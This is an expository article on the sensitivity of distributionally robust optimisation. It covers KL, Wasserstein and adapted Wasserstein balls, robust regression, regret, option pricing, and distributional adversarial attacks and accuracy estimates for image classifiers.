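The KL slope can also be larger than the Wasserstein slope. Suppose half of a data set shows cats and half shows dogs, and a classifier has a loss of 0 on every cat and 5 on every dog, with zero gradient at every image. The Wasserstein slope is 0. The standard deviation of the loss is 2.5, so the KL slope is about 3.5. If the proportion of dogs later increases, the expected loss will rise. The KL ball includes changes in the proportions of cats and dogs, while a Wasserstein ball with an infinite distance between labels keeps them fixed.

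The KL ball is the wrong set for altered images because it contains only reweightings of the images already in the data set. A network with zero loss on every training image therefore has zero worst-case loss over a KL ball of any radius, even if an attacker could easily fool it. The modeller could first replace the data with a smooth density, but Bartl and colleagues point out that such extra assumptions are often hard to justify from the data and add model uncertainty of their own.

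### Other ways of limiting the weights

The KL divergence belongs to a family called φ-divergences, which have the form E_P[φ(L(X))] for a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) gives φ(t) = t log t − t + 1 as the choice that produces KL. If φ is smooth with its minimum at 1, only its curvature there affects the slope. To see this, write L = 1 + δu, where u has mean zero because the weights must still add up to 1. Then

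E_P[φ(1 + δu)] ≈ ½ δ² φ″(1) E_P[u²],

so a radius of δ² limits E_P[u²] to about 2/φ″(1). The loss rises by δE_P[uf], which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most δ√(2/φ″(1)) times the standard deviation of f. The attacker reaches this limit by making u proportional to f − E_P[f].

*Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applies this slope to a Bayesian posterior, which describes a modeller's remaining uncertainty about the parameters of a data model, so the standard deviation is across parameter values. A separate sensitivity measures the effect of errors in the distribution of outcomes at each parameter value.

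Total variation, the share of mass that differs between two distributions, is not smooth in this way. The attacker moves a share δ of the mass from where the loss is lowest to where it is highest. The slope is therefore the highest loss minus the lowest, and a single extreme data point can determine it.

| Set around P | Radius | Slope | For sin(10x) | For the cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
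| Kullback–Leibler | δ² | √2 × standard deviation of the loss | 1 | 3.5 |
| Total variation | δ | Highest loss minus lowest loss | 2 | 5 |
| Wasserstein, p = 2 | δ | Root mean square of the gradient | 7.1 | 0 |

*Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) recommends choosing the set by the kind of sensitivity that the modeller wants to reduce. This seems better than choosing for convenience, which often favours KL because its formulas are simple. The paper also warns that protecting a decision against errors in one tail of the cost distribution can make it more fragile to errors in the other.

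### Variance penalties

Since the slope for a smooth φ-divergence is a multiple of the standard deviation, training against a small ball is nearly the same as adding a standard-deviation penalty to the expected loss. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, show that the two are often exactly the same. They use φ(t) = ½(t − 1)², which gives the chi-squared divergence. With n data points, losses fᵢ, mean loss f̄ and standard deviation s, the best weights are

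(1/n) × ( 1 + √2 δ (fᵢ − f̄)/s ),

and the worst-case loss is exactly f̄ + √2 δs, provided that none of these weights is negative.

For example, three data points with losses 0, 0 and 3 have mean 1 and standard deviation √2, so the formula gives 1 + 2δ. At δ = 0.5, the worst-case weights are ⅙, ⅙ and ⅔, and the loss is 2. At δ = 1, all the weight is on the third point, and the loss is 3. For larger δ, the worst-case loss stays at 3, but the formula keeps rising. For a KL ball, the slope is also 2, but the exact worst-case loss at δ = 0.5 is 2.04.

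Duchi and Namkoong set δ² = ρ/n for a fixed ρ, so the ball shrinks as the sample size n grows. For a bounded loss with positive variance, the probability that the formula is exact then approaches 1 exponentially fast in n.

In this work the exact worst case replaces the first-order expression, whereas usually the first-order expression is used to approximate the worst case. The penalised loss is generally not convex in θ, even when f is, but the worst-case loss is then convex because it is a supremum of convex functions of θ. For example, with f = |θ − X| and X uniform on {−2, −1, 0, 1, 2}, the standard deviation of f is about 0.75 at θ = 0 and √2 for every θ beyond the data. It is not convex, since a convex function cannot be constant on both sides and lower in between.

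The worst-case loss has another advantage at larger budgets. Suppose the three losses above change from 0, 0 and 3 to 0.5, 0.5 and 3, so that two examples get worse and none improves. At δ = 2, the penalised loss falls from 5 to about 4.7 because the losses are less spread out, while the true worst case remains 3. A variance penalty with a large coefficient can therefore reward a model for doing worse on easy examples, which the robust problem never does.

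In classification experiments, Duchi and Namkoong found that their method improved performance on rare classes and slightly reduced it on common ones. Ordinary training can fit a rare class poorly because the class contributes little to the average loss, whereas the robust method gives more weight to examples with higher losses.

A penalty on divergence leads to the variance instead of the standard deviation. Suppose the attacker maximises E_Q[f] − D_φ(Q‖P)/t, where a larger t makes reweighting cheaper. The result that Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) use in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* is, when stated for losses,

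E_P[f] + t Var_P f / (2φ″(1)) + o(t),

with skewness and a form of kurtosis in the higher-order terms. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) draws the same contrast: the worst-case loss rises with the square root of a limit on the divergence, but linearly in the penalty parameter. For KL, an attacker facing a given t chooses a budget of about δ = t√(Var_P f/2). The implied budget therefore changes with the model, as it does when Sinha and colleagues fix the price λ for moving images.

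### Sets that preserve a mean

A modeller sometimes knows certain averages exactly and wants to exclude distributions that violate them. Write this knowledge as E_Q[Φᵢ(X)] = 0 for functions Φ₁, …, Φ_k, and suppose the reference distribution already satisfies it. For a fixed model, Bartl and colleagues show that the Wasserstein slope becomes

inf over c₁, …, c_k of ( E_P[ ‖∇f(X) + c₁∇Φ₁(X) + … + c_k∇Φ_k(X)‖∗^q ] )^(1/q).

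If the modeller also chooses the model, the slope is the smallest such value among the models that are optimal at zero budget. The theorem requires that the loss grow more slowly than |x|ᵖ and that the constraint gradients not cancel each other at almost every data point.

It is easy to see why the formula gives an upper bound. Adding cᵢΦᵢ to the loss doesn't change the expected loss under any distribution that satisfies the constraints, since Φᵢ averages to zero under all of them. So for any choice of coefficients, the unconstrained slope of the altered loss is an upper bound on the constrained slope. By the theorem, the smallest of these bounds equals the constrained slope.

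The constraint that preserves the mean of one-dimensional data uses Φ(x) = x − x₀, whose gradient is 1. At p = 2 the best c is minus the average gradient, and the slope is the standard deviation of the gradient. For example, let f(x) = x² and let the data have mean 3 and variance 1. The constraint reduces the slope from 2√10 ≈ 6.3 to 2, because it prevents all the data from moving away from zero together. The exact worst case under the constraint is 9 + (1 + δ)², which also has slope 2. If the data had mean zero, the constraint would make no difference, because the worst-case shift would already preserve the mean.

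Fixing a covariance works similarly. Suppose the loss is (x₁ + x₂)², where x₁ and x₂ are the independent returns of two assets, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The slope at p = 2 is 4, and it falls to about 2.8 if E[X₁X₂] must stay at zero, because the attacker can still make each asset more volatile but cannot make them move together.

### The price of a call option

Option pricing needs a constraint of this kind. In a market without interest or dividends, a consistent pricing distribution must have a mean equal to today's share price S₀. Let x be the final share price divided by S₀. A call option with strike K, the agreed price, pays max(S₀x − K, 0). The gradient of this payoff is S₀ if the share finishes above the strike and 0 if it finishes below. If m is the probability of finishing at or above the strike, the standard deviation of the gradient is

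Υ = S₀ √( m(1 − m) ).

The slope is largest, at S₀/2, when the option is equally likely to finish on either side of the strike.

If the mean were not fixed, the slope would be S₀√m. For an option with m = 0.95, this is 0.97S₀, compared with 0.22S₀ when the mean is fixed. Such an option behaves almost like the share itself, whose price is known today, so most of the apparent uncertainty comes from distributions inconsistent with that price.

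Bartl and colleagues suggest calling a portfolio of options neutral if the payoffs it will receive and the payoffs it owes have the same slope, but a portfolio that is neutral in this sense can have a larger slope than any option in it. Suppose a trader buys a call with m = 0.84 and sells one with m = 0.16 on the same share. Both have slope 0.37S₀, so the portfolio is neutral. But its combined gradient is S₀ between the two strikes, where the share finishes with probability 0.68, and zero elsewhere, so its slope is 0.47S₀. It would be safer to compute the slope of the combined payoff.

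### Data that unfold over time

If the loss depends on a sequence X₁, …, X_T, the modeller must also decide how the attacker may make the values depend on each other. Lam, who uses the waiting time of the 100th customer in a queue as an example, keeps the values independent, all with the same unknown distribution. Let g(x) be the sum over t of the expected loss given that X_t = x. The slope for a KL ball around the common distribution is then √(2 Var g(X)). If the loss is X₁X₂ and each value has mean 1 and variance 1, then g(x) = 2x and the slope is about 2.8. If the mean is 0 instead, g is zero everywhere and the slope is zero, because the attacker cannot make the two values depend on each other.

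A Wasserstein ball around the distribution of the whole sequence allows such dependence, but it also lets the attacker use information from the future. Suppose X₁ is always 0 and X₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In a second model, Y₂ is the same coin toss, but Y₁ is ±0.01 with the same sign as Y₂. The two models are 0.01 apart in Wasserstein distance. Yet someone who sees the first value before betting on the second can expect no gain under the X model and wins every time under the Y model. The value of the best decision can therefore jump under a tiny change of model, which no linear estimate can describe.

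The adapted Wasserstein distance prevents this by allowing only bicausal couplings. In such a coupling, once we know the original sequence up to time t, knowing the moved sequence up to time t doesn't help us predict the original's future. The same holds with the sequences swapped. In the example, Y₁ reveals Y₂ but must not reveal X₂, so the models are about 1.41 apart at order 2.

Bartl and Wiesel (2022), in *Sensitivity of multiperiod optimization problems with respect to the adapted Wasserstein distance*, prove that the slope for this distance is

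Υ = ( Σ_t E_P[ | E_P[ ∂_t f(X) | X₁, …, X_t ] |^q ] )^(1/q),

where ∂_t f is the derivative of the loss with respect to the value at time t. Each derivative gives way to its conditional expectation, its average given what is known at time t. The proof follows the one for the ordinary slope with one extra step. The attacker has to choose the movement Z_t at time t without knowing the future, so the first-order gain E[∂_t f · Z_t] stays the same when the conditional expectation replaces ∂_t f.

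Consider again the loss X₁X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let p = 2. The derivatives with respect to X₁ and X₂ are X₂ and X₁. An ordinary attacker moves each value in proportion to the other and gets a slope of √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41. Under the adapted distance, the attacker doesn't know X₂ when moving X₁, and the conditional expectation of X₂ is 0. The attacker therefore leaves X₁ alone and uses the whole budget to move X₂ in proportion to X₁, which gives a slope of 1. Replacing derivatives with their conditional expectations can't increase the terms in the formula, so the adapted slope never exceeds the ordinary one for the same movement cost.

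A shift of this kind may send two different histories to the same value. The moved sequence then no longer identifies the original, so the coupling is not bicausal. Bartl and Wiesel solve this by rounding each moved value to a fine grid and encoding the original value in the small remainder. The extra movement can be made arbitrarily small.

The same formula holds when someone makes decisions along the way, with the best decisions for the reference distribution inserted into f. Bartl and Wiesel's theorem covers bounded decisions and losses that are strongly convex in those decisions. They also treat problems of when to stop, such as when to sell an asset, provided there is a single best stopping rule. In both cases the decision maker may adapt to the new distribution, so the theorem gives the largest value, across the distributions considered, of the lowest achievable loss. They leave open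 the usual DRO problem, where the decision is fixed before the distribution is chosen, because the adapted ball is neither convex nor compact when there are several periods.

### Levels, increments and martingales

*Sensitivity of causal distributionally robust optimization* (Jiang and Obłój, 2024) measures movements by changes in the increments X_t − X_(t−1) instead of the levels. Raising one increment also raises every later level without adding to the measured movement, so the derivative for time t is the sum of ∂_t f and all later derivatives. For the loss X₁X₂, the conditional expectations are now X₁ at both times, and the adapted slope is 1.41 instead of 1. The choice between levels and increments should reflect the errors that the modeller expects, since an error in one day's measurement affects only that day's level, while an error in one day's growth also affects all later levels.

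The results also cover martingales, which are processes whose expected next value, given the past, equals the current value. Pricing models have this property when the interest rate is zero. For p = 2, the estimate subtracts from each conditional expectation given the information at time t the part that was already predictable at time t − 1, which amounts to applying the fixed-mean formula at every step.

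One of their examples is an Asian option, which pays the amount by which the average price exceeds the strike. With prices X₀, …, X_N, the slope is

( Σ_n ((N + 1 − n)/(N + 1))² E[ (π_n − π_(n−1))² ] )^(1/2),

where π_n is the probability, given the prices up to time n, that the average will finish at or above the strike. The slope thus depends on how much each price changes this probability, with more weight on early prices because they affect more of the average.

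In a two-step example, the price starts at 0 (after subtracting a constant), each step is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the strike is 0.5. The average exceeds the strike only if the price rises twice, which has probability ¼ at the start, ½ after a first rise and 0 after a first fall. The formula gives a slope of √(1/24) ≈ 0.20. The attacker's worst change makes both possible first steps larger, but makes the second step larger only after a rise, because after a fall the option can no longer pay.

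A parametric analysis would enlarge every step equally. This would raise the option's price by only about 0.18 per unit of budget, because some of the movement is wasted on paths where the option is already worthless. Jiang and Obłój find the same pattern with ten steps, where the parametric sensitivity captures the main risk but the non-parametric sensitivity is larger.

In continuous time, which errors the ball contains depends on how the cost scales as the steps become shorter. Under one scaling, the attacker can change only the drift, the predictable part of the movement. No other martingale is then within a finite distance of the reference one, so the slope under the martingale constraint is zero. Jiang and Obłój use a second scaling that also allows the volatility to change. They apply it to a log contract, which pays minus the logarithm of the share's growth factor. With constant volatility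 σ and maturity T, the price is σ²T/2 and the slope is σ²√T, or 0.02 and 0.04 for σ = 0.2 and one year. To first order, the worst change for this contract is a constant rise in volatility, so the ordinary parametric sensitivity equals the slope once both use the same scale.

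## How does the best model change as the uncertainty grows?

The first-order estimate of V(δ) doesn't require finding the robust model. If the model itself is needed, it can also be approximated linearly for small budgets.

Let L(θ) = E_P[f(X, θ)] be the ordinary loss, θ₀ its minimiser, and θ_δ the model with the smallest worst-case loss at budget δ. A second theorem of Bartl and colleagues gives the rate at which θ_δ moves away from θ₀. As δ goes to zero,

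(θ_δ − θ₀)/δ → −H⁻¹ ∇Υ(θ₀),

where H is the Hessian of L with respect to the parameters and ∇Υ is the gradient of the sensitivity, also with respect to the parameters. For p = 2 and Euclidean movements,

∇Υ(θ₀) = E_P[ ∇_θ∇ₓf(X, θ₀) ∇ₓf(X, θ₀) ] / Υ(θ₀).

Near θ₀ the ordinary loss L is shaped like a bowl, and adding δΥ tilts it. The minimum moves towards models with a smaller Υ until L rises as fast as δΥ falls. It moves farther in directions where L curves less.

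To first order, the modeller can also find the robust model by doing an ordinary fit with each data point x moved to x + δT(x). Here T is the worst-case shift from the proof of the slope theorem, computed once at θ₀. This works because ∇Υ(θ₀) equals E_P[∇_θ∇ₓf(X, θ₀) T(X)], which is the rate at which the parameter gradient of the training loss changes as δ grows from zero.

The worst-case loss may not be differentiable in θ at its minimum, so a proof that sets its derivative to zero can fail. Bartl and colleagues give the example f(x, θ) = θx + θ² with a single data point at 0, where the worst-case loss is θ² + δ|θ| and has a kink at its minimum. They instead use the ordinary loss L, which is smooth. Since θ_δ minimizes the worst-case loss, the parameter gradient under the worst-case distribution must be roughly zero there. That distribution differs from P by about the shift δT, so the gradient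 of L at θ_δ must be about −δ∇Υ(θ₀). Multiplying by H⁻¹ turns this gradient into a change in parameters.

The theorem assumes that θ₀ lies inside the allowed set, that the robust models converge to θ₀, and that f is twice continuously differentiable with limited growth. It also excludes cases where ∇ₓf is zero at some data points but would change with θ. The kinked example is such a case, and a network that fits its training data perfectly under the squared error generally is too.

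### When the Hessian is singular

H must also be invertible. Networks with more parameters than the training data can determine usually have directions in which the training loss stays constant, so H⁻¹ doesn't exist.

Suppose two inputs are always equal in the training data, and a linear model predicts y by ax₁ + bx₂. If the best fit has a + b = 2, every pair (a, b) on that line fits equally well. But an attacker can move the two inputs separately. With Euclidean movements and some residual error, the worst-case loss of a model on the line initially grows with the budget δ at a rate proportional to √(a² + b²), which is smallest at (1, 1). The robust model is therefore close to (1, 1) for every small positive δ. If ordinary training ended at (2, 0), the robust model is about 1.4 away however small δ is, so a derivative cannot describe the change.

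A unique minimum can also be too flat for the formula to apply. If L = θ⁴ and Υ falls at rate 1 as θ rises, L + δΥ is smallest at θ = (δ/4)^(1/3). At δ = 0.001 this is 0.063, or 63 times the budget. If H is only close to singular, the formula gives a finite answer, but it may be useless. With a curvature of 0.0001 in some direction and Υ changing at rate 1, the formula gives a parameter shift of 100 at δ = 0.01, which is probably far outside the region where L is close to quadratic.

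### Shrinkage in linear regression

In linear regression we can compare the formula with exact answers. Let y = 2x + noise, where x and the noise are independent, the noise has mean 0 and variance 1, and E[x²] = 1. The attacker may move x but not y, and p = 2. As before, the worst-case loss of a coefficient a is

( √(1 + (2 − a)²) + δ|a| )².

Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives (2 − a)/√(1 + (2 − a)²) = δ, so the robust coefficient is 2 − δ/√(1 − δ²). The theorem's first-order estimate uses the second derivative of L = 1 + (2 − a)², which is 2, and the derivative of Υ(a) = 2|a|√(1 + (2 − a)²) at a = 2, which is also 2. The estimate is therefore 2 − δ.

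| Budget δ | Robust coefficient | First-order value | Expected loss L | Slope Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.8995 | 1.9 | 1.010 | 3.82 |
| 0.2 | 1.796 | 1.8 | 1.042 | 3.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.423 | 1.5 | 1.333 | 3.29 |

The robust coefficient reaches zero at δ ≈ 0.89 and stays there, while the first-order value at that budget is still 1.11.

With several inputs, the robust problem is to minimise √L(a) + δ‖a‖∗ over the vector of coefficients a. If the attacker's movements are Euclidean, this is a relative of ridge regression, a standard method that penalises the ℓ₂ norm of the coefficients. If they are ℓ∞, it is the square-root LASSO, which penalises the ℓ₁ norm. Let a₀ be the ordinary least-squares fit and D = E[xxᵀ] the matrix of second moments of the inputs. Then H = 2D, and ∇Υ is 2√L(a₀) times the gradient of the penalty norm. Bartl and colleagues obtain

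- ridge version: a_δ ≈ a₀ − δ√L(a₀) D⁻¹ a₀/‖a₀‖₂
- square-root LASSO: a_δ ≈ a₀ − δ√L(a₀) D⁻¹ sign(a₀).

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the residual variance is 1, and a₀ = (3, 0.1). At δ = 0.05, the ridge version lowers both coefficients by 1.7%, while the LASSO lowers each by 0.05, which halves the smaller one. The ridge version multiplies the coefficients by 1 − δ√(1/R² − 1), where R² is the share of the variance of y that the inputs explain, so the coefficients shrink more when the fit is poor.

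The factor D⁻¹ can make correlated inputs behave differently. With a correlation of 0.9 and a₀ = (2, 0.5), the ridge formula gives about (1.80, 0.67) at δ = 0.05. The smaller coefficient grows because spreading the weight over two similar inputs makes the model less sensitive to changes in either one.

Bartl and colleagues test the LASSO formula on 2,000 simulated observations with ten independent normal inputs, whose true coefficients range in size from 0.2 to 3. They report a remarkable fit between the exact and first-order shifts. This is an easy test, since D is close to the identity and there are 200 observations per coefficient. Strongly correlated inputs would be a harder one. For exactly uncorrelated inputs, the same calculation as in one variable gives a shift of δ/√(1 − 10δ²) for every coefficient, until the smallest coefficient reaches zero at δ ≈ 0.17. The first-order shift, δ,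 is about 5% too small at δ = 0.1.

### Does a robust fit predict better on new data?

A modeller usually has only N samples from the true distribution. Let θ* be the best model for that distribution. The ordinary fit differs from θ* by a random error of order 1/√N, and the robust fit differs from the ordinary fit by about δH⁻¹∇Υ. If δ = c/√N for a constant c, the two are of the same order, and √N(θ_δ − θ*) converges in distribution to

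H⁻¹( G − c∇Υ(θ*) ),

where G is normal with mean zero and has the same covariance as the gradient ∇_θ f(X, θ*). Blanchet, Murthy and Si (2019), in *Confidence Regions in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation*, proved this central limit theorem for p = 2 and losses that are convex in the parameters, using the dual problem. Bartl and colleagues recover it by applying their own theorem to the sample and adding the standard limit for the ordinary fit. They still need the stronger assumptions of Blanchet and colleagues to show that the estimates of H and ∇Υ from the sample converge, so it's unclear whether their route could cover many more losses.

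If δ shrinks faster than 1/√N, the robust shift becomes negligible compared with the sampling error. If δ shrinks more slowly, the shift dominates. For example, with δ = N^(−1/4) and N = 10,000, the sampling error is of order 0.01 and the shift is of order 0.1.

The loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by about ½(θ_δ − θ*)ᵀH(θ_δ − θ*). Since G has mean zero, the average excess is

( E[GᵀH⁻¹G] + c² ∇ΥᵀH⁻¹∇Υ ) / (2N).

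The term with c² is never negative, so to leading order robust training cannot lower the average loss on new data from the same distribution. In the one-variable regression the average excess is (1 + c²)/N, so choosing c = 1 doubles it. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proves more generally that, under suitable smoothness conditions, no way of using the data, including regularisation, DRO and Bayesian methods, improves on the ordinary fit to first order. The result applies to the whole distribution of the excess loss, not just its average, so a risk-averse modeller has no reason to prefer another method either.

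Robust training can still help through smaller terms. For the ridge version with the ten inputs above and N = 2,000, a standard calculation for normal errors gives a best budget of about 0.001, which lowers the average excess by only about 0.02%. All these comparisons assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. A robust model is meant for data whose distribution has shifted, so its loss on unshifted data mainly measures the performance given up for robustness.

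Blanchet and colleagues also cover the case where several models are optimal for the true distribution. With δ = c/√N and a bounded parameter set, the robust fit converges to the optimal model that minimises Z(θ) + cΥ(θ), where Z is sampling noise and Υ is the slope. This noise doesn't fade as N grows, so two large samples can lead to different models, though a larger c puts more weight on the slope.

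### Choosing the budget from the trade-off

Blanchet and colleagues suggest choosing δ statistically. They collect every model that is optimal for at least one distribution in the ball, and set δ to the smallest radius at which this collection contains θ* with a given probability, such as 95%. In the one-variable regression, that radius is about 0.88/√N. The ball only has to contain some distribution whose best model is θ*, which is much easier than containing the true distribution, so the radius can shrink like 1/√N even when the data have many dimensions. However, the average excess loss is then about 1.8 times that of the ordinary fit.

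Gotoh and colleagues object that there is no reason to expect a 95% confidence level to be related to good performance. They also criticise choosing δ by cross-validation, which tests each model on held-out data, because it measures only the expected cost. This criticism seems right, because held-out data come from the same distribution as the training data, so by the results above cross-validation will often favour a budget close to zero.

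Their alternative is to choose δ from the plot of expected loss against slope. The worst-case loss is close to L + δΥ, where L is the expected loss and Υ is the slope, so solving the robust problem for a range of δ nearly traces the plot's efficient frontier. The modeller can then stop at the point where reducing the slope further would raise the expected loss too much.

The regression table shows such a frontier. Raising δ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the slope by 0.18 and raises the expected loss by 0.01. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the slope by 0.38 but raises the expected loss by 0.29. To first order, δ is the increase in expected loss that the modeller accepts for each unit of slope removed. The actual rate at δ = 0.1 is 0.12.

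In an inventory example, Gotoh and colleagues simulate 100 past values of demand and use a chi-squared ball to choose how much to stock. At a radius of 0.114 (δ² in the notation used here), the sensitivity falls by 10%, from 211 to 190, and the expected profit falls by 22%, from 13.2 to 10.3. They say that there is no correct size for the ball, because the choice depends on the decision maker and the application.

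The best decision can move in different directions depending on the uncertainty set. In this example, the ordinary solution is to order 24 units. A chi-squared ball of radius 1.7 raises the order to 44, while a set that only caps how much any outcome's probability may grow lowers it to 18. With a Wasserstein ball of order 1, the slope is the same for every order quantity between the lowest and highest demand. Changing the quantity within that range therefore doesn't reduce sensitivity, and the robust order equals the ordinary one over a wide range of uncertainty budgets.

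### Minimising regret instead of loss

A worst-case loss can be high just because the distribution is bad for every model. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025) therefore minimise the largest regret over the ball, where regret is again measured against the best model for the same distribution.

The first-order term vanishes at a unique ordinary optimum θ₀ because an attacker can cause regret only by moving the data so that another model does better than θ₀. Suppose there is one parameter and the other model is a distance d from θ₀. The two models' loss gradients with respect to the data differ by an amount proportional to d, so moving the data can lower the other model's loss relative to that of θ₀ by about γδd, where γ is the q-th root of the average q-th power of ‖∇ₓ∂_θ f‖∗. But on the original data, the other model's loss is higher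 by about ½Hd². Its net advantage, γδd − ½Hd², is largest at d = γδ/H, where it equals γ²δ²/(2H), which is second order in δ.

Fiechtner and Blanchet prove the general version and show that the regret-optimal model differs from θ₀ by less than first order. In the one-variable regression, γ² = 20 and H = 2, so the worst-case regret of the ordinary coefficient is about 5δ², or 0.05 at δ = 0.1. Lowering the coefficient to 1.9, the DRO solution, roughly doubles this regret to 0.105, because the data may also shift in a way that favours a coefficient above 2.

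When the loss is jointly quadratic in the decision and the data, neither is constrained, and p ≥ 2, the ordinary solution minimises the worst-case regret at every budget. Suppose a firm makes θ units at cost θ² and sells them at an uncertain price 2x, where x has mean 1. At a budget of δ = 0.1, the DRO decision is to make 0.9 units, while the regret-optimal decision is still to make 1.

When several models are optimal, a first-order term returns, and the regret rule selects the optimal model whose loss gradients differ least, in the worst case, from those of the other optimal models. In the example with two equal inputs, this is again (1, 1) if the modeller limits the size of the coefficients. Without a limit, the worst-case regret jumps from zero to the mean squared residual as soon as δ is positive, because even a tiny shift in the data can make another model on the line much better than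 the chosen one.

Regret and DRO can also move the decision in opposite directions. Fiechtner and Blanchet consider a newspaper seller who buys papers at 0.1 and sells them at 2. Demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and they use an order-2 ball with δ = 10.

| Rule | Order | Lowest expected profit in the ball | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 116.60 | 167.36 | 6.04 |
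| DRO | 111.54 | 167.57 | 8.79 |
| Regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 3.07 |

A missed sale costs 1.9 and an unsold paper only 0.1, so the regret rule orders more papers. DRO orders fewer, which raises guaranteed profit by just 0.21. The regret solution differs clearly from the ordinary one here because the loss has a kink where demand equals the order and the budget is as large as the standard deviation of demand.

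Regret is harder to compute than the worst-case loss. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that evaluating regret is NP-hard even for a class of piecewise linear losses for which DRO is tractable. Minimizing regret also gives weak protection against a deliberate attacker. If altered images fool every available classifier equally, each classifier has low regret even though it fails.

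## How is the estimate used to attack and to score image classifiers?

The worst-case shift from the proof of the slope theorem gives each image a direction and a distance to move. Bai and colleagues use this shift to attack image classifiers under a distributional budget. They also use the slope Υ to estimate how much accuracy a classifier would keep under such an attack. The estimate takes about as much computation as one attack step.

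### Turning the shift into an attack

A single shift follows the gradient at the original image. The gradient changes as the image moves, so a stronger attack takes many small steps and computes a new gradient each time. Every step replaces each image x by

proj_δ( x + α h(∇ₓf(x)) · ( ‖∇ₓf(x)‖∗ / Υ )^(q−1) ),

where α sets the step size, h(g) is the best direction for a gradient g, and Υ is the slope for the images in their current positions. The projection proj_δ returns the attacked data to the Wasserstein ball. The attack then clips pixel values to between 0 and 1.

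Two well-known attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, are special cases. At p = ∞, the exponent q − 1 is zero, so the last factor is 1 and every image moves the same distance. With ℓ∞ movements, h(g) consists of the signs of the entries of g, so each step adds α times the sign of the gradient. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size δ. Projected gradient descent, a standard test of pointwise robustness, takes repeated smaller steps with a projection. At p = 2, all the pixels in an image still change by the same amount, but this amount is proportional to the ℓ₁ norm of that image's gradient.

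The projection is simple at p = ∞, because each image has its own allowance. With ℓ∞ movements, the attacker cuts any pixel change larger than δ back to δ. At finite p, all the images share one allowance. If the attacked data are a distance d from the original, Bai and colleagues multiply every movement by δ/d. For example, suppose two images have moved by 0.02 and 0.05, and δ = 0.03. At p = 2 the distance d is 0.038, so both movements shrink by 21%, to 0.016 and 0.039. A pointwise attacker would leave the first at 0.02 and cut the second to 0.03.

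Computing d exactly means finding the matching between 10,000 original images and 10,000 altered ones that gives the smallest distance. To save time, Bai and colleagues match each image with its own altered copy. The resulting distance is never smaller than d, so keeping it within the budget keeps the attacked data within the budget too.

### Why cross-entropy wastes the budget

A pointwise attacker can move an image that the network already misclassifies without reducing how far it can move other images. At finite p, moving that image uses budget that the attacker could have used to make the network misclassify another one. Cross-entropy makes this problem severe because its gradient is usually largest on misclassified images.

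Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for one image and 0.05 for another, and its scores are equally sensitive to changes in both images. The gradient of the cross-entropy is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct label. At p = 2, the attack therefore moves the second image 19 times as far as the first and uses 99.7% of the budget, measured in squared distance, on an image that is already misclassified.

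Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2026), in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*, describe the same problem with a limit on the average distance inputs are moved. They add an entropy term to the attacker's objective to discourage moving misclassified inputs further. Their attack was stronger than the fast gradient sign method on synthetic data and MNIST, especially at small distortions. The comparison is fairly weak because the fast gradient sign method takes one step and moves every input equally far.

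Bai and colleagues change the loss instead. They start from the difference of logits ratio, where logits are the network's raw class scores. If the correct class has score z_y and the three highest scores are z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ z₍₃₎, the loss on a correctly classified image is

−( z_y − z₍₂₎ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ).

On a misclassified image, z₍₁₎ replaces z₍₂₎ in the numerator, which makes the loss positive. The rectified version sets the loss on misclassified images to zero. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, both versions give −0.5 if the correct class scores 5. If the correct class scores 3, the ordinary version gives 0.5 and the rectified version gives 0.

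Under the rectified loss, misclassified images have zero gradient, so the attack leaves them where they are. An image that crosses the decision boundary during the attack also stops moving. If the projection later pulls it back across the boundary, its gradient is no longer zero and the attack pushes it forward again.

### Accuracy under the distributional attack

Bai and colleagues compare the three losses on the leading RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10, using 50 steps per attack. Their pointwise benchmark is AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any one succeeds. The table gives average accuracy.

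| Movements and budget | Pointwise, AutoAttack | Order 2, cross-entropy | Order 2, logits ratio | Order 2, rectified logits ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| ℓ₂, 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

An order-2 attacker can do anything a pointwise attacker can, so the true order-2 accuracy in the first row is at most 57.66%. The attacks with cross-entropy and the ordinary logits ratio therefore leave accuracy well above its worst-case value. With the rectified loss, accuracy is 12 points below the pointwise figure for ℓ∞ and 14 points below for ℓ₂.

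Even the rectified attack doesn't find every possible error. Bai and colleagues tested it on 1,000 correctly classified images from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They first ran an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches, one image at a time, for the smallest movement that fools the network. It succeeded on all 1,000 images with a root mean square movement of 0.000711, so the true adversarial accuracy at that budget is zero. Given the same budget, the rectified attack fooled the network on 934 images, for a measured accuracy of 6.6%. It took about 50 minutes, compared with 4.5 hours for the Carlini and Wagner attack, but it ran on a newer type of processor.

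### Spending the budget where it causes errors

The attack moves each image by a distance that depends on the size of the gradient, but the budget needed to cause an error depends on the image's distance to the decision boundary. The attack therefore uses some of its budget on images that never cross the boundary, and it can push others further than necessary. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by separating the search for errors from the division of the budget.

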